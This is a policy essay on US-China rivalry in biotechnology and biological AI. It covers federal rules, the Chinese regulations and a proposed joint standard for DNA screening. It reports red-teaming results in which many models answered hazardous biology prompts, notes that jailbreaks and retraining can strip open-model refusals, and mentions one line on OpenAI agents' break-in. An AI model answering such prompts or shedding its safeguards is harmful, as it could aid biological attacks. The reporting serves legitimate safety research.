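The federal government describes biotechnology as a race with China, though it also tells its grantees to buy screened DNA. A country that believes it is in a race has a reason to drop safeguards to move faster. Since 2025, however, American policy has mostly tried to cut Chinese companies off from federal money and American investment, which does little to raise or lower the risk of an epidemic.

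### What the Commission told Congress

In 2022, Congress set up the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) to advise it on keeping the American lead. The main result was the report *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, published in April 2025. The commissioners wrote that a little over a year earlier they had still considered the United States ahead, but they now believed it was falling behind in key areas and had about three years to respond.

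Their strategy was to "make America innovate faster, and slow China down". To speed up American research and industry, they asked for at least $15 billion over five years, simpler approval for familiar kinds of product, and a single portal for biological data. To slow China, they wanted to restrict American investment there and prevent China from obtaining Americans' genetic data. They also wanted to bar companies that work with national security agencies or the health department from using certain Chinese suppliers.

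The commissioners complained that the government relies on moratoria and lists of dangerous organisms without routinely checking how much these improve safety or hinder research, but they did not ask for weaker safeguards. They proposed a single body to fund new biosecurity tools, enforce DNA screening, license high-containment laboratories and collect reports of mistakes without punishing those who admit them. They also favoured working on safety standards with other countries, "including China where prudent".

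The Commission wanted to put this body in the Department of Commerce, partly because the department has a culture of promoting innovation. But a department that promotes an industry may not be objective about its risks. Bloomfield and colleagues raised the same objection to NIH rules on hazardous data.

The weakest part of the Commission's case is its claim that if China reaches the coming breakthrough first, the United States "will never catch up". The commissioners' own example of military aviation suggests otherwise, since they recall that America fell behind before the First World War, then took the field seriously and came to dominate it. China's rise in biotechnology is also a case of a latecomer catching up. A lead of a few years can still be valuable, but it is a much weaker reason to take risks than a permanent lead.

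By January 2026, Congress had acted on 32 provisions reflecting the Commission's advice, 21 of which had become law, according to NSCEB's *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026). The White House had acted on nine recommendations. These counts weight a staff training course the same as a multibillion-dollar research fund, so they are a poor measure of how much has changed.

Some of the largest changes to research went in the opposite direction. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) notes that the commissioners finished their work before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in biomedical research funding to elite universities and pushed out a quarter of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) staff. These cuts could slow American biology more than any biosecurity rule described so far.

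In 2026 the administration did more to speed up biotechnology. National Law Review's *2 Tracks, 1 Enterprise Strategy* describes an FDA plan from June to keep early clinical trials in the United States, and a pilot programme that helps new drug factories through the approval process. The FDA chose seven of more than 80 applicants for the pilot.

### How far China has caught up

The Commission's figures show a large and fast change.

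| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clinical trials started by companies based in China | 3% (2013) | 28% (2023) |
| Deals in which Chinese biotechnology companies licensed their inventions to others | 15 (2019) | 33 (2023) |
| China's share of the most-cited papers in synthetic biology | 13% (2010) | 60% (2023) |
| America's share of the same papers | 45% (2010) | 7% (2023) |

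These numbers are three years old, and the gap in licensing has probably narrowed or closed. BioSpace's *US explores China biotech restrictions, exempts licensing deals* reports that China may be taking the majority of licensing deals in 2026. It also cites the deal adviser Locust Walk, which sees a surge in mergers and acquisitions among American biotechnology companies as evidence that the competition is more even than it appears from licensing alone.

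Each measure has its limits. Starting a trial doesn't mean that the drug works, and in 2023 the FDA approved only three new drugs made by biological processes in China. The publication figures cover synthetic biology, only one part of the field, and researchers tend to cite their compatriots, which favours countries with many scientists. But China's progress is probably real, because the measures track different things and all moved in the same direction.

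Biological AI models are harder to compare. The United States and China together produce most of those in Epoch AI's catalogue, and many come from international collaborations. The Commission highlights BioMap, a company founded by the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Baidu, which announced a life-science model with more than 100 billion parameters, two and a half times as many as Evo 2. Yet Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, called Evo 2 the largest biological model in 2025, apparently judging by the computing power used in training. Neither measure is a good guide to which model is more useful, as the laptop-trained GEMME shows.

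### What a lead in drugs means for security

The most direct security worry is American dependence on Chinese supplies. In a 2024 industry survey cited by the Commission, 79% of American biopharmaceutical companies depended on Chinese contractors for at least part of their manufacturing. The commissioners imagine China developing a cure for cancer and withholding it during a crisis over Taiwan. They note that in late 2024 China had already cut off American access to gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors.

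This is a good reason to build factories outside China and keep stockpiles, but it has little to do with safeguards on biological AI. Many of the medicines that Americans import from China are old and simple, such as ibuprofen, and a better protein-design model wouldn't move their production to the United States. Licensing deals may even reduce the danger, because an American company that holds the rights to a Chinese invention can have it made elsewhere, although this takes time.

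Leading in medicine is also weak evidence of who could build the worst weapons. The Commission notes that the Soviet Union ran an industrial-scale bioweapons programme in the 1980s. America's world lead in biotechnology, which the Commission dates to the 1970s, didn't prevent it. A government that wants such weapons needs some competent scientists and a willingness to break a treaty, and it can have both without a successful drug industry.

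A lead in biotechnology matters most for defence. A country that can quickly design and make vaccines, antibodies and diagnostic tests is harder to hurt, whoever starts the outbreak. The Commission also makes this argument, calling mastery of biotechnology the best deterrent. This is a reason to spend more on research and manufacturing and to give trustworthy defenders access to powerful tools, but it doesn't mean developers must give those tools to everyone.

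### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its *AI Action Plan* in July 2025. It opens with the statement that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI (reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy*, 2025). Yet the plan's official outline lists investment in biosecurity in the same chapter as tighter export controls on computing hardware.

Three of its measures would reduce biological risk:

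- Institutions with federal research money must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen, and the government must enforce this instead of relying on voluntary declarations.
- DNA makers and the government should develop a way to share data about customers who may be fraudulent or malicious.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, should test frontier models for national security risks, including biological ones.

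The DNA-screening policy of November 2026 carries out much of the first measure. Hopkins expected the second to need money from Congress. On the third, she advised CAISI to focus on dangers that could cause a pandemic, because dozens of expensive tests for lesser harms would be hard to sustain. She also wanted CAISI to offer tests to developers of the most capable biological models, and thought very few qualified.

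To speed up research, the plan would, among other measures, give scientists more computing power, improve biological datasets and encourage open-weight models. Encouraging open weights can conflict with the biosecurity measures. The plan also suggests sequencing the genomes of organisms on federal lands to train future biological models. Hopkins doubts that all of this data should be public, because adversaries could use it to train models with serious potential for misuse. The NSCEB similarly complains that China exploits open data from abroad while protecting its own. In both cases, the rivalry with China is a reason for more restraint, at least in sharing data.

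### BIOSECURE and the limits on investment

President Trump signed the BIOSECURE Act on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. According to Latham & Watkins' *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law Limiting Grants With Biotechnology Companies of Concern*, the act bars federal agencies from buying biotechnology equipment or services from listed companies. Federal contractors may not use those companies' products to carry out government contracts, and grant recipients may not spend federal money on them. Existing contracts are exempt for five years.

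Earlier drafts of the BIOSECURE Act named five Chinese companies. The final version names none and instead provides two ways to list a company, according to Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). One starts from the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", and the other lets the White House budget office apply criteria set out in the law.

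The budget office must publish the first list by 18 December 2026. According to Tiber Creek Group's *Fiscal Year 2026 NDAA* (2025), it then has 180 days to issue guidance, and regulators have a further year to change the federal purchasing rules. The ban on companies from the Pentagon's list starts 60 days after the rules change, which will be around August 2028 if officials use all the time they have.

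The case of WuXi AppTec, which makes ingredients for leukaemia and HIV drugs, shows that being named can hurt a company long before any ban. The Pentagon added it to the military list on 8 June 2026, and the company sued three days later. On 7 August a federal court blocked the listing. National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update* reports that the Pentagon had justified the listing in one sentence. As part of its evidence, the Pentagon claimed that a fund linked to a state aviation company held 5.32% of WuXi AppTec. The fund actually owned about 0.001% of the company, and 5.32% was the share of the fund's portfolio invested in it.

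By then, customers and suppliers had cancelled contracts and moved work to competitors. The Pentagon has since taken WuXi AppTec off its list but may put it back, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). The budget office can still list the company by the other route. The court found only that the government's evidence didn't support its conclusion, so WuXi AppTec may still pose a risk. But such a basic error suggests that officials under pressure to act against China don't always check their case carefully.

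A second law, the COINS Act, restricts American investment in sensitive Chinese industries. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed adding biotechnology to those industries, including vaccines, cell and gene therapies and many ordinary drugs. The proposal exempts licensing deals and was open for comment until 7 December. The Treasury acknowledged that restrictions could themselves harm national security if they damaged public health or American companies. "We cannot restrict our way to success," John Crowley, who heads the industry's main trade group, responded in a statement quoted by BioSpace.

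John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the proposal. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026), he complained that American money was going to China while laboratories with "higher ethical standards" stood empty at home. If higher standards are a reason to do research in America, lowering them to beat China would undermine the case for doing it there.

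US investment rules already cover some biological AI. Legal 500's *Outbound And Down* (2026) puts the threshold for banned deals at 10^24 training operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Training Evo 2 took about 2.2 × 10^24. An American investor therefore generally can't fund a Chinese company to build a model like Evo 2, but anyone in China can download Evo 2 for free. The rule may slow Chinese companies slightly by denying them American capital and expertise, but it doesn't control who uses the most capable open models.

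| Policy | Speeds research | Excludes or slows Chinese firms | Reduces biological risk | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission report | $15 billion, simpler approvals, shared data | Limits on suppliers, investment and data | One biosecurity body, enforced DNA screening | 21 related provisions were law by January |
| AI Action Plan | Computing, datasets, open models | Export controls on computing hardware | DNA screening, tests of frontier models | DNA-screening policy issued |
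| BIOSECURE Act | No | Bars federal money for listed suppliers | Not directly | First list due in December |
| Biotechnology investment rule | No | Bars many investments in Chinese firms | Not directly | Proposed |

BIOSECURE and the investment rule could well slow American drug development, at least for some years. Companies that depend on Chinese contractors will have to find and test replacements, which may be slower or more expensive. People who oppose safeguards on biological AI for fear of delaying cures should worry about this too, and probably more, since far more drug companies use Chinese contractors than build AI models of dangerous viruses.

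### The case that caution costs lives

The best argument against safeguards is that they can delay drugs that would save lives, and it doesn't depend on China. A death caused by a drug arriving a year late is as great a loss as a death in an epidemic, but nobody holds an inquiry into the delay, so regulators have a standing reason to be too cautious. Drug development also needs help. The number of drugs approved per billion dollars of research, after inflation, halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2012, according to the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*. That amounts to a fall of more than a hundredfold.

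Suppose, for illustration, that one new drug arrives each year, each saves 10,000 lives a year, and a safety rule delays each by six months. The delay would then lead to 5,000 deaths a year. If an engineered pandemic would kill 10 million people, the rule would have to lower the yearly chance of one by at least 0.05 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. Nobody can measure so small a change, so people who disagree about the rule rely on their general attitudes to risk.

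Small laboratories also object that safety requirements burden them more than large companies. A $50,000 safety audit would barely affect a large company's budget, but it would take a quarter of a university group's $200,000 grant. Lu and Lewis, in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, a 2025 article in Trends in Biotechnology, add that biological models are harder to test than chatbots. A tester can read a chatbot's answer, but finding out whether a designed molecule works may require a laboratory experiment, which costs money and could itself be dangerous. If only companies can afford to comply, safety rules will also concentrate biological work in fewer organizations.

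Defenders also need many of the tools that worry regulators, such as models that predict how a virus will change. The Belfer Center paper treats both too much and too little regulation as threats to national security. It also calls American dominance essential, arguing that the United States can't assume its rivals will accept the same ethical limits.

### Rules that touch few projects

The usual reply is that good rules would affect very little research. In the invented example, if a rule delays only one drug in a hundred, the expected deaths from delay fall from 5,000 a year to 50. To offset those deaths, the rule needs to cut the yearly chance of a pandemic by only 1 in 200,000. Two pieces of work suggest that rules could be this narrow. The data controls proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues would leave the vast majority of biological data open, and the Global Risk Index rated only 13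 of 57 advanced tools red.

Assuming that the delayed projects are a random sample biases the calculation in the rule's favor. Rules on dangerous viruses would mainly delay vaccines and antiviral drugs, which are especially valuable in an epidemic. Even narrow rules therefore need fast decisions and exceptions for emergencies.

RAND's August 2026 plan tries to reconcile speed with restraint. According to Axios, its nine measures aim to control access to hazardous information, make materials harder to get, detect misuse early and deter attackers. Steph Guerra, the lead author, worries more about open tools and data from universities and research institutes than about drug companies, because much of the companies' data is already private. She supports large public projects to produce data for curing diseases, but would reserve the most hazardous datasets for legitimate scientists.

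The plan also treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. If a country can detect an outbreak early and respond within weeks, an attacker has less to gain by starting one. Preparedness doesn't require anyone to withhold a model, and it would also help against natural epidemics, so people who disagree about safeguards should be able to agree on paying for it. However, deterrence works only on attackers who weigh their chances of success, and some may not.

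Lu and Lewis want governments to guard against the risks of biological AI and also to fund beneficial work that markets neglect, such as new antibiotics and treatments for very rare diseases. They also want governments to develop standard safety tests, run them centrally and perhaps require developers to have their models tested. This largely answers the complaint about small laboratories, because taxpayers would pay for the tests instead of developers.

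The Belfer Center paper recommends that private auditors licensed by the government check models against safety goals the government sets, starting with frontier models. Competition between auditors might keep prices down, but auditors who depend on developers for business may be tempted to be lenient with them. Central testing seems better suited to biological models, most of which come from universities with little money for audits.

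Some of the Belfer Center's other proposals would affect far more people. It recommends federal licences for sensitive laboratory equipment, with approval before each purchase and a record of every transfer. Depending on what counts as sensitive, this could affect thousands of laboratories that don't work with dangerous viruses. The claim that safeguards barely affect ordinary science holds for only some proposals, so its supporters have to defend it separately for each rule.

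### No brakes, and a voluntary accord

In September 2026, after several AI executives had called for a slower pace, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Days later, on 29 September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

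The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. None of these terms is specific to biology. An auditor could look at a company's biological safeguards, but no law requires the company to fix what the auditor finds.

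The accord also leaves out most of the people who build biological AI models, since no university signed it.

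## What Chinese developers and regulators do

No Chinese company signed the White House accord, and Americans who oppose safeguards often argue that restraint at home is pointless if China won't match it. On this view, a would-be attacker refused by an American chatbot will download a Chinese one instead.

Chinese language models refuse far fewer hazardous biology questions than the most cautious American models. But some American and European models are about as permissive as the Chinese ones, the best Chinese open models are some months behind the best closed models, and the Chinese government has its own reasons to fear an epidemic. American restraint therefore still improves safety, though less than it would if everyone matched it.

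### How Chinese models answer hazardous questions

SecureBio's refusal benchmark allows the broadest comparison. In the paper behind it, *BioTIER* (2026), Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues report that between April and July 2026 they gave 52 models 398 prompts that a public chatbot should refuse. They ran each prompt ten times, without trying to trick the model. Unless a filter blocked the answer, three other language models judged by majority vote whether it gave the substance of what was requested. A full answer with a warning still counted as an answer.

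| Model | Country | Weights | Hazardous prompts refused | Retest on 2 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | Closed | 96.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | Closed | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | US | Closed | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | US | Closed | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | US | Open | 47.1% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | Closed | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | China | Open | 33.4% | – |
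| Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Open | Under 30% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | Open | Under 30% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | Open | 5.6% | – |

Two recent Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba refused between 30% and 50% of the prompts.

Claude refused far more prompts than DeepSeek, but refusal rates don't divide neatly by country. Models from the French company Mistral refused only about 10%, as did Google's Gemini 2.5 models, the predecessors of the more cautious Gemini 3 series. In the July retest, someone using only the four American models could have got answers to about 60% of the hazardous prompts, while DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 95%.

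These scores measure whether a model answers, not whether the answer is right. An old model that readily gives wrong instructions may be less dangerous than one that usually refuses but occasionally gives good ones. Nearly all the models, including Claude, also did badly on one hazardous topic, which Marshall and colleagues do not name for safety reasons.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports the US government's own test of a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Publicly known tricks for getting round safeguards often made its answers less detailed.

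CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters on and the Chinese models with no added filters. This is a fair way to measure the danger, because someone who downloads a model gets no filter with it. It is a less fair measure of how careful Chinese companies are, since they may filter the versions they host, which CAISI didn't test. The American models in the biology comparison were also all closed, so the result doesn't separate the effect of nationality from the effect of openness.

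BioTIER helps to separate the effect of a model's country of origin from the effect of open weights. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B refused 47% of the hazardous prompts and GLM-5.2 refused 33%, a much smaller difference than that between GLM-5.2 and Claude. Meta's Llama did worse than GLM-5.2. Most of the gap between the two countries' models therefore seems to arise because leading Chinese developers publish their weights and leading American ones mostly don't.

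GLM-5.2 looks worse in a third evaluation, by the non-profit SaferAI, which found that the model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This is compatible with the BioTIER result, because nearly two-thirds of BioTIER's refusal prompts concern the most hazardous information, which models probably refuse more readily than ordinary dual-use work.

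### Why open safeguards come off

Someone who downloads an open model gets its trained refusals but not the company's filters, and can retrain or edit the model to remove the refusals. CAISI warns that its tests understate how easily people could misuse such a model, since the tests used only prompts.

The same is true of open models from California. It also means the difference between refusing 33% and 47% of hazardous prompts matters mainly for casual users, because a determined user can bring either rate close to zero. A developer who wants more lasting protection has to act before publishing the weights.

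In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company was worried about hacking, and there is no sign that biology played a part. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would be unable to control how people modify or use the model after release. The delay was short, but it shows that at least one Chinese developer has postponed a release over concerns about misuse.

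Permissive models also have legitimate uses. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after safeguards had kept American models from helping. A vaccine laboratory that can't pass an American company's vetting might likewise turn to a Chinese open model. Strict American filters could therefore shift honest biologists, along with their money and feedback, towards Chinese developers.

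### How far behind open models are

The delay that a closed company's safeguards provide depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Most estimates of this lag are between four and seven months, but few concern biology.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, finds that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

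| Estimate | What it compares | Lag | Concerns biology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Overall capability of open and closed models | About 4 months | Not specifically |
| CAISI | Overall capability: GLM-5.2 is similar to GPT-5.2 | About 6 months | Not specifically |
| CAISI | Hacking: GLM-5.2 is similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months | No |
| AISI | Hacking: two Chinese open models | 4 to 7 months | No |
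| SaferAI, reported by The Next Web | Hacking and biology: GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | "A few months" | Partly |

The British and American institutes jointly tested a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, but UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) again deals with hacking. The lag in biology could be shorter or longer. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, says the best Chinese models are already comparable with leading Western ones on tests of dual-use biology. These tests mostly involve answering questions, so they can't show whether a model would help someone in a laboratory.

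A delay of a few months still has some value. To use invented numbers, suppose free access to some ability raises the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point a year. If one company withholds it and an open model catches up after five months, the company has avoided about 0.4 percentage points of risk. If every developer withheld it for ten years, they would avoid about 10 percentage points, so the company acting alone achieves about 4% as much.

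People who call restraint pointless treat that 4% as zero, while some supporters of safeguards talk as if it were close to 100%. The true figure depends mostly on how others use the five months. It would be higher if DNA makers improved their checks in that time, because the improvement would still help after the open model arrived.

### Chinese biological models and the conotoxin tool

Chinese developers also build many specialised biological models, including open models based on AlphaFold 3's approach and BioMap's very large life-science model. The best-known models whose developers removed training data for safety, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, are both American, and no Chinese developer of a genome or protein model is well known for doing the same.

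Some Chinese models may lack virus data for reasons other than caution. The genomics company BGI and the research institute Zhejiang Lab released Genos in 2025. Its developers trained it mainly on human genomes because they wanted to study human genetics. Such a model may be poor at virus tasks, but its developers gave up nothing they wanted, so the lack of virus data is little evidence of how cautious they are. They might include viruses in their next model if that became useful.

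In 2024 Chinese researchers described an AI tool for designing conotoxins, and their work caused concern abroad. Cone snails use these small proteins to paralyse their prey. Some conotoxins are dangerous to people, but conotoxins also act very precisely on nerves, and one is the basis of an approved drug for severe pain. The tool is therefore a typical dual-use case, and its existence doesn't show that anyone intended harm.

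The conotoxin tool is weak evidence that China is uniquely reckless. Toxins can poison the people exposed to them but can't spread from person to person, so the case for secrecy is much weaker for a toxin tool than for a tool for modifying viruses. American companies also find this kind of work hard to judge. In one of the five cases Anthropic disclosed in September, its safeguards let through most of a project to design molecules based on venom. A better criticism of toxin tools in any country would be that their developers rarely say what they did to assess the risk of misuse before publishing.

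### What Chinese rules require

China has more binding law on biotechnology and AI than its portrayal as an unrestrained rival suggests. But this law mostly covers laboratories and public chatbots, and the documents that directly address AI and biological weapons are advisory.

| Document | Legal force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Law (in force since April 2021) | Binding | Organisations need approval or registration for higher-risk biotechnology research. Buyers must register listed equipment and biological materials, and individuals may not buy them |
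| Interim Measures on generative AI (August 2023) | Binding | Companies answer for what their public services generate, and many must pass a security assessment |
| Trial measures on research ethics review (December 2023) | Binding | Institutions doing sensitive work in life science or AI need an ethics committee, and outside experts must review the riskiest projects |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Guidance | Developers should guard against AI spreading knowledge of biological and other weapons |
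| Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines (2021) | Voluntary | Scientists and institutions should adopt codes of conduct to prevent misuse |

Of China's laws, the Biosecurity Law comes closest to regulating DNA synthesis, the step needed to turn an AI-designed sequence into physical DNA. According to ChinaTalk, a few of its sections could plausibly be read as calling for DNA screening. A likely example is its requirement to trace listed biological materials. However, China has no national rule that clearly requires DNA makers to screen every order, so a company that skips screening can argue that it has broken no law.

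The generative AI measures apply to services for the public in China. They exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public, and they set no biological threshold like those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. They can also do little about an open model once someone abroad has downloaded it. Under the ethics measures, the riskiest projects include creating new species that could seriously affect human health or the environment. Training a protein model on public data probably wouldn't fall into that category.

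The AI Safety Governance Framework comes from a national committee on cybersecurity standards. Its first version, issued in 2024, advised developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training sets, which amounts to data exclusion. Developers who ignore this advice face no direct penalty, although Chinese regulators sometimes turn such guidance into formal standards. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites a China specialist who sees the committee's recent guidance, which frankly describes weaknesses in Chinese models, as a sign that China is taking AI risks more seriously.

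Chinese companies have also signed safety pledges. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Z.ai (then called Zhipu) signed the same international safety commitments as OpenAI and Anthropic, which include setting thresholds for unacceptable risk. Later that year, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge to test their models for safety. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a voluntary framework with "red lines" at which a developer should stop work on a model.

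The refusal tests suggest that these promises and guidelines have had limited effect on biology so far, probably because regulators have not made it a priority. Chinese regulators can make companies train refusals into their models. Chinese chatbots routinely decline, for example, to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. If regulators cared as much about virology, they could presumably get similar results, at least on the services Chinese companies host.

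Enforcement in Chinese biotechnology has sometimes followed a scandal. After the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, a court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China then tightened its criminal law. The case shows that the state will punish scientists who embarrass it. It is weaker evidence that inspectors catch dangerous projects early, and outsiders have little information to judge whether they do.

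### Pressures on Chinese developers

Z.ai is a good example of the profit pressure. CAISI reports that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. By mid-July its market value had reached about $65 billion, roughly 600 times the previous year's revenue. A company with that valuation has to grow very quickly to satisfy its investors. It could lose many customers through a long delay, and refusing more biology questions would attract few new ones.

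Chinese companies also compete with each other. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 one month after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. If Z.ai had held back GLM-5.2 for three months of biological testing, it would have lost its turn as the leading open developer.

That position brings prestige as well as customers. Z.ai first offered a version of GLM-5.3 anonymously, under the name Ox Alpha, and revealed that it was the developer after the model had become popular. It then released the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use them. By giving a model away, a less famous company can prove itself to foreign developers at little expense, much as a university group can when seeking citations.

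The Chinese government encourages this openness. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping urged countries in July to take advantage of open-source AI, and later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. He warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". Many poorer countries would agree, and their scientists benefit from free models. But a Chinese company that withheld its models' weights because of biological risks would go against national policy as well as its own commercial interest.

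In the Chinese argument, rivalry with America appears as suspicion of American motives. At the first formal US-China talks on AI risks, held in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that China naturally views any American proposal for limits "as being a trap".

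Americans say that caution is pointless because China will ignore it, while Chinese officials suspect that American calls for caution are meant to keep China behind. Each side has some evidence for its view, since Chinese models do have weaker safeguards and American export controls are an attempt to slow Chinese AI. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that learns it is only slightly behind is tempted to cut corners on safety.

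### The case for talking about DNA screening

Both governments have reason to worry about small groups or individuals using AI to start an epidemic. In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith argues that uncontrolled open-source tools serve no state's interest, and wants the two countries to share intelligence on them and seek common screening standards. This is narrower than an AI treaty, since neither government would have to give up a weapon or a technological lead.

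ChinaTalk proposes starting with DNA screening. About 34% of the world's DNA makers are in China, so an American rule alone leaves attackers with many other suppliers. Screening works no matter which model produced the design, so it is also the best answer to the claim that American restraint is pointless. A Chinese open model with no safeguards is much less useful to an attacker who can't get the DNA.

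About 200 companies sell gene-length DNA, roughly 68 of them in China. If every company outside China screened and none inside did, 66% of companies would be screening. Sentinel Bio's staff want 80% by 2030, which would also require about 28 Chinese companies to screen, fewer than half of those in the country.

In the Sentinel Bio model, 66% coverage would bring large benefits, but only if attackers can't tell which companies screen. They could tell if everyone knew that the companies that don't screen were all in China. Covering the last third of the market would therefore matter more then than if those companies were scattered at random.

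China could build on existing efforts to screen DNA orders. According to ChinaTalk, BGI's synthesis business and GenScript both belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen. Chinese researchers increasingly raise the subject, and Chinese companies and experts have worked with IBBIS, the non-profit that develops screening standards. The Chinese government already checks most people's identities for other purposes, which could make it easier to check who is ordering DNA. And after Covid-19, Xi presumably doesn't want another pandemic to begin in China.

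An agreement on screening DNA orders would be easier to check than one on AI training. An inspector can't tell from outside what data a company used to train a model, but can place test orders with a DNA maker and see whether it fills them. But a company might treat foreign buyers more strictly than domestic ones, so China would have to allow some test orders from inside the country or let a trusted third party place them. People would also argue over the results, as they did over the American test in 2025.

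ChinaTalk distinguishes between "contingent" cooperation, in which each side needs the other to act at the same time, and "demonstrated" cooperation, in which each side does something it wants to do anyway and shows that it has done it. Cutting nuclear weapons requires contingent cooperation because a country that disarms alone becomes weaker. Screening DNA orders is closer to demonstrated cooperation. If America screens and China cheats, America is still safer than before, and Chinese DNA makers gain a price advantage of perhaps 1.5% plus the orders that careful companies refuse.

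Serious obstacles remain. The United States can't easily ask China for a mandatory law when Congress hasn't passed one, and the November US policy covers only people with federal research funding. American biotechnology policy also gives Chinese companies little reason to help. Early drafts of the BIOSECURE Act named five companies to exclude from federal business, including BGI, one of the firms that already promise to screen.

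Sharing information would be harder than agreeing on a rule. A joint list of hazardous sequences might reveal what each side's scientists consider most dangerous, and DNA makers would hesitate to give a foreign government the names of customers they had turned away. A first agreement could leave out both the list and the names. Each government could require screening under its own law, let a neutral body send test orders to its companies, and publish the share they caught.

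### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The two governments followed up the talks in Switzerland once before President Biden left office, agreeing in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries, according to the Los Angeles Times.

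After a summit in Washington in late September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. The first talks were due in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said future discussions could cover the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. This put biology within the scope of the talks but did not commit either side to act on it.

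The warning channel suits hacking better than biology. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems. He added that both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. In an outbreak, it might take weeks for either government to learn that AI had played a part. A biological warning would be more useful earlier, for instance when a company finds that a new model has crossed a dangerous threshold, but companies and governments would be much more reluctant to share that finding.

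In November Bessent told an audience in the United States that the dialogue had been established and that the direct channel was being set up.

He said both governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This comes from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, but it quotes him directly. An exchange on testing could help with biological risks if it included the refusal tests on which Chinese models do badly, though he didn't mention such tests.

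Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened its controls on technology exports. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account, but announced no major breakthrough. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders the same day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Neither government appears to have announced a formal session of the dialogue or any agreement on biological AI or DNA screening by then.

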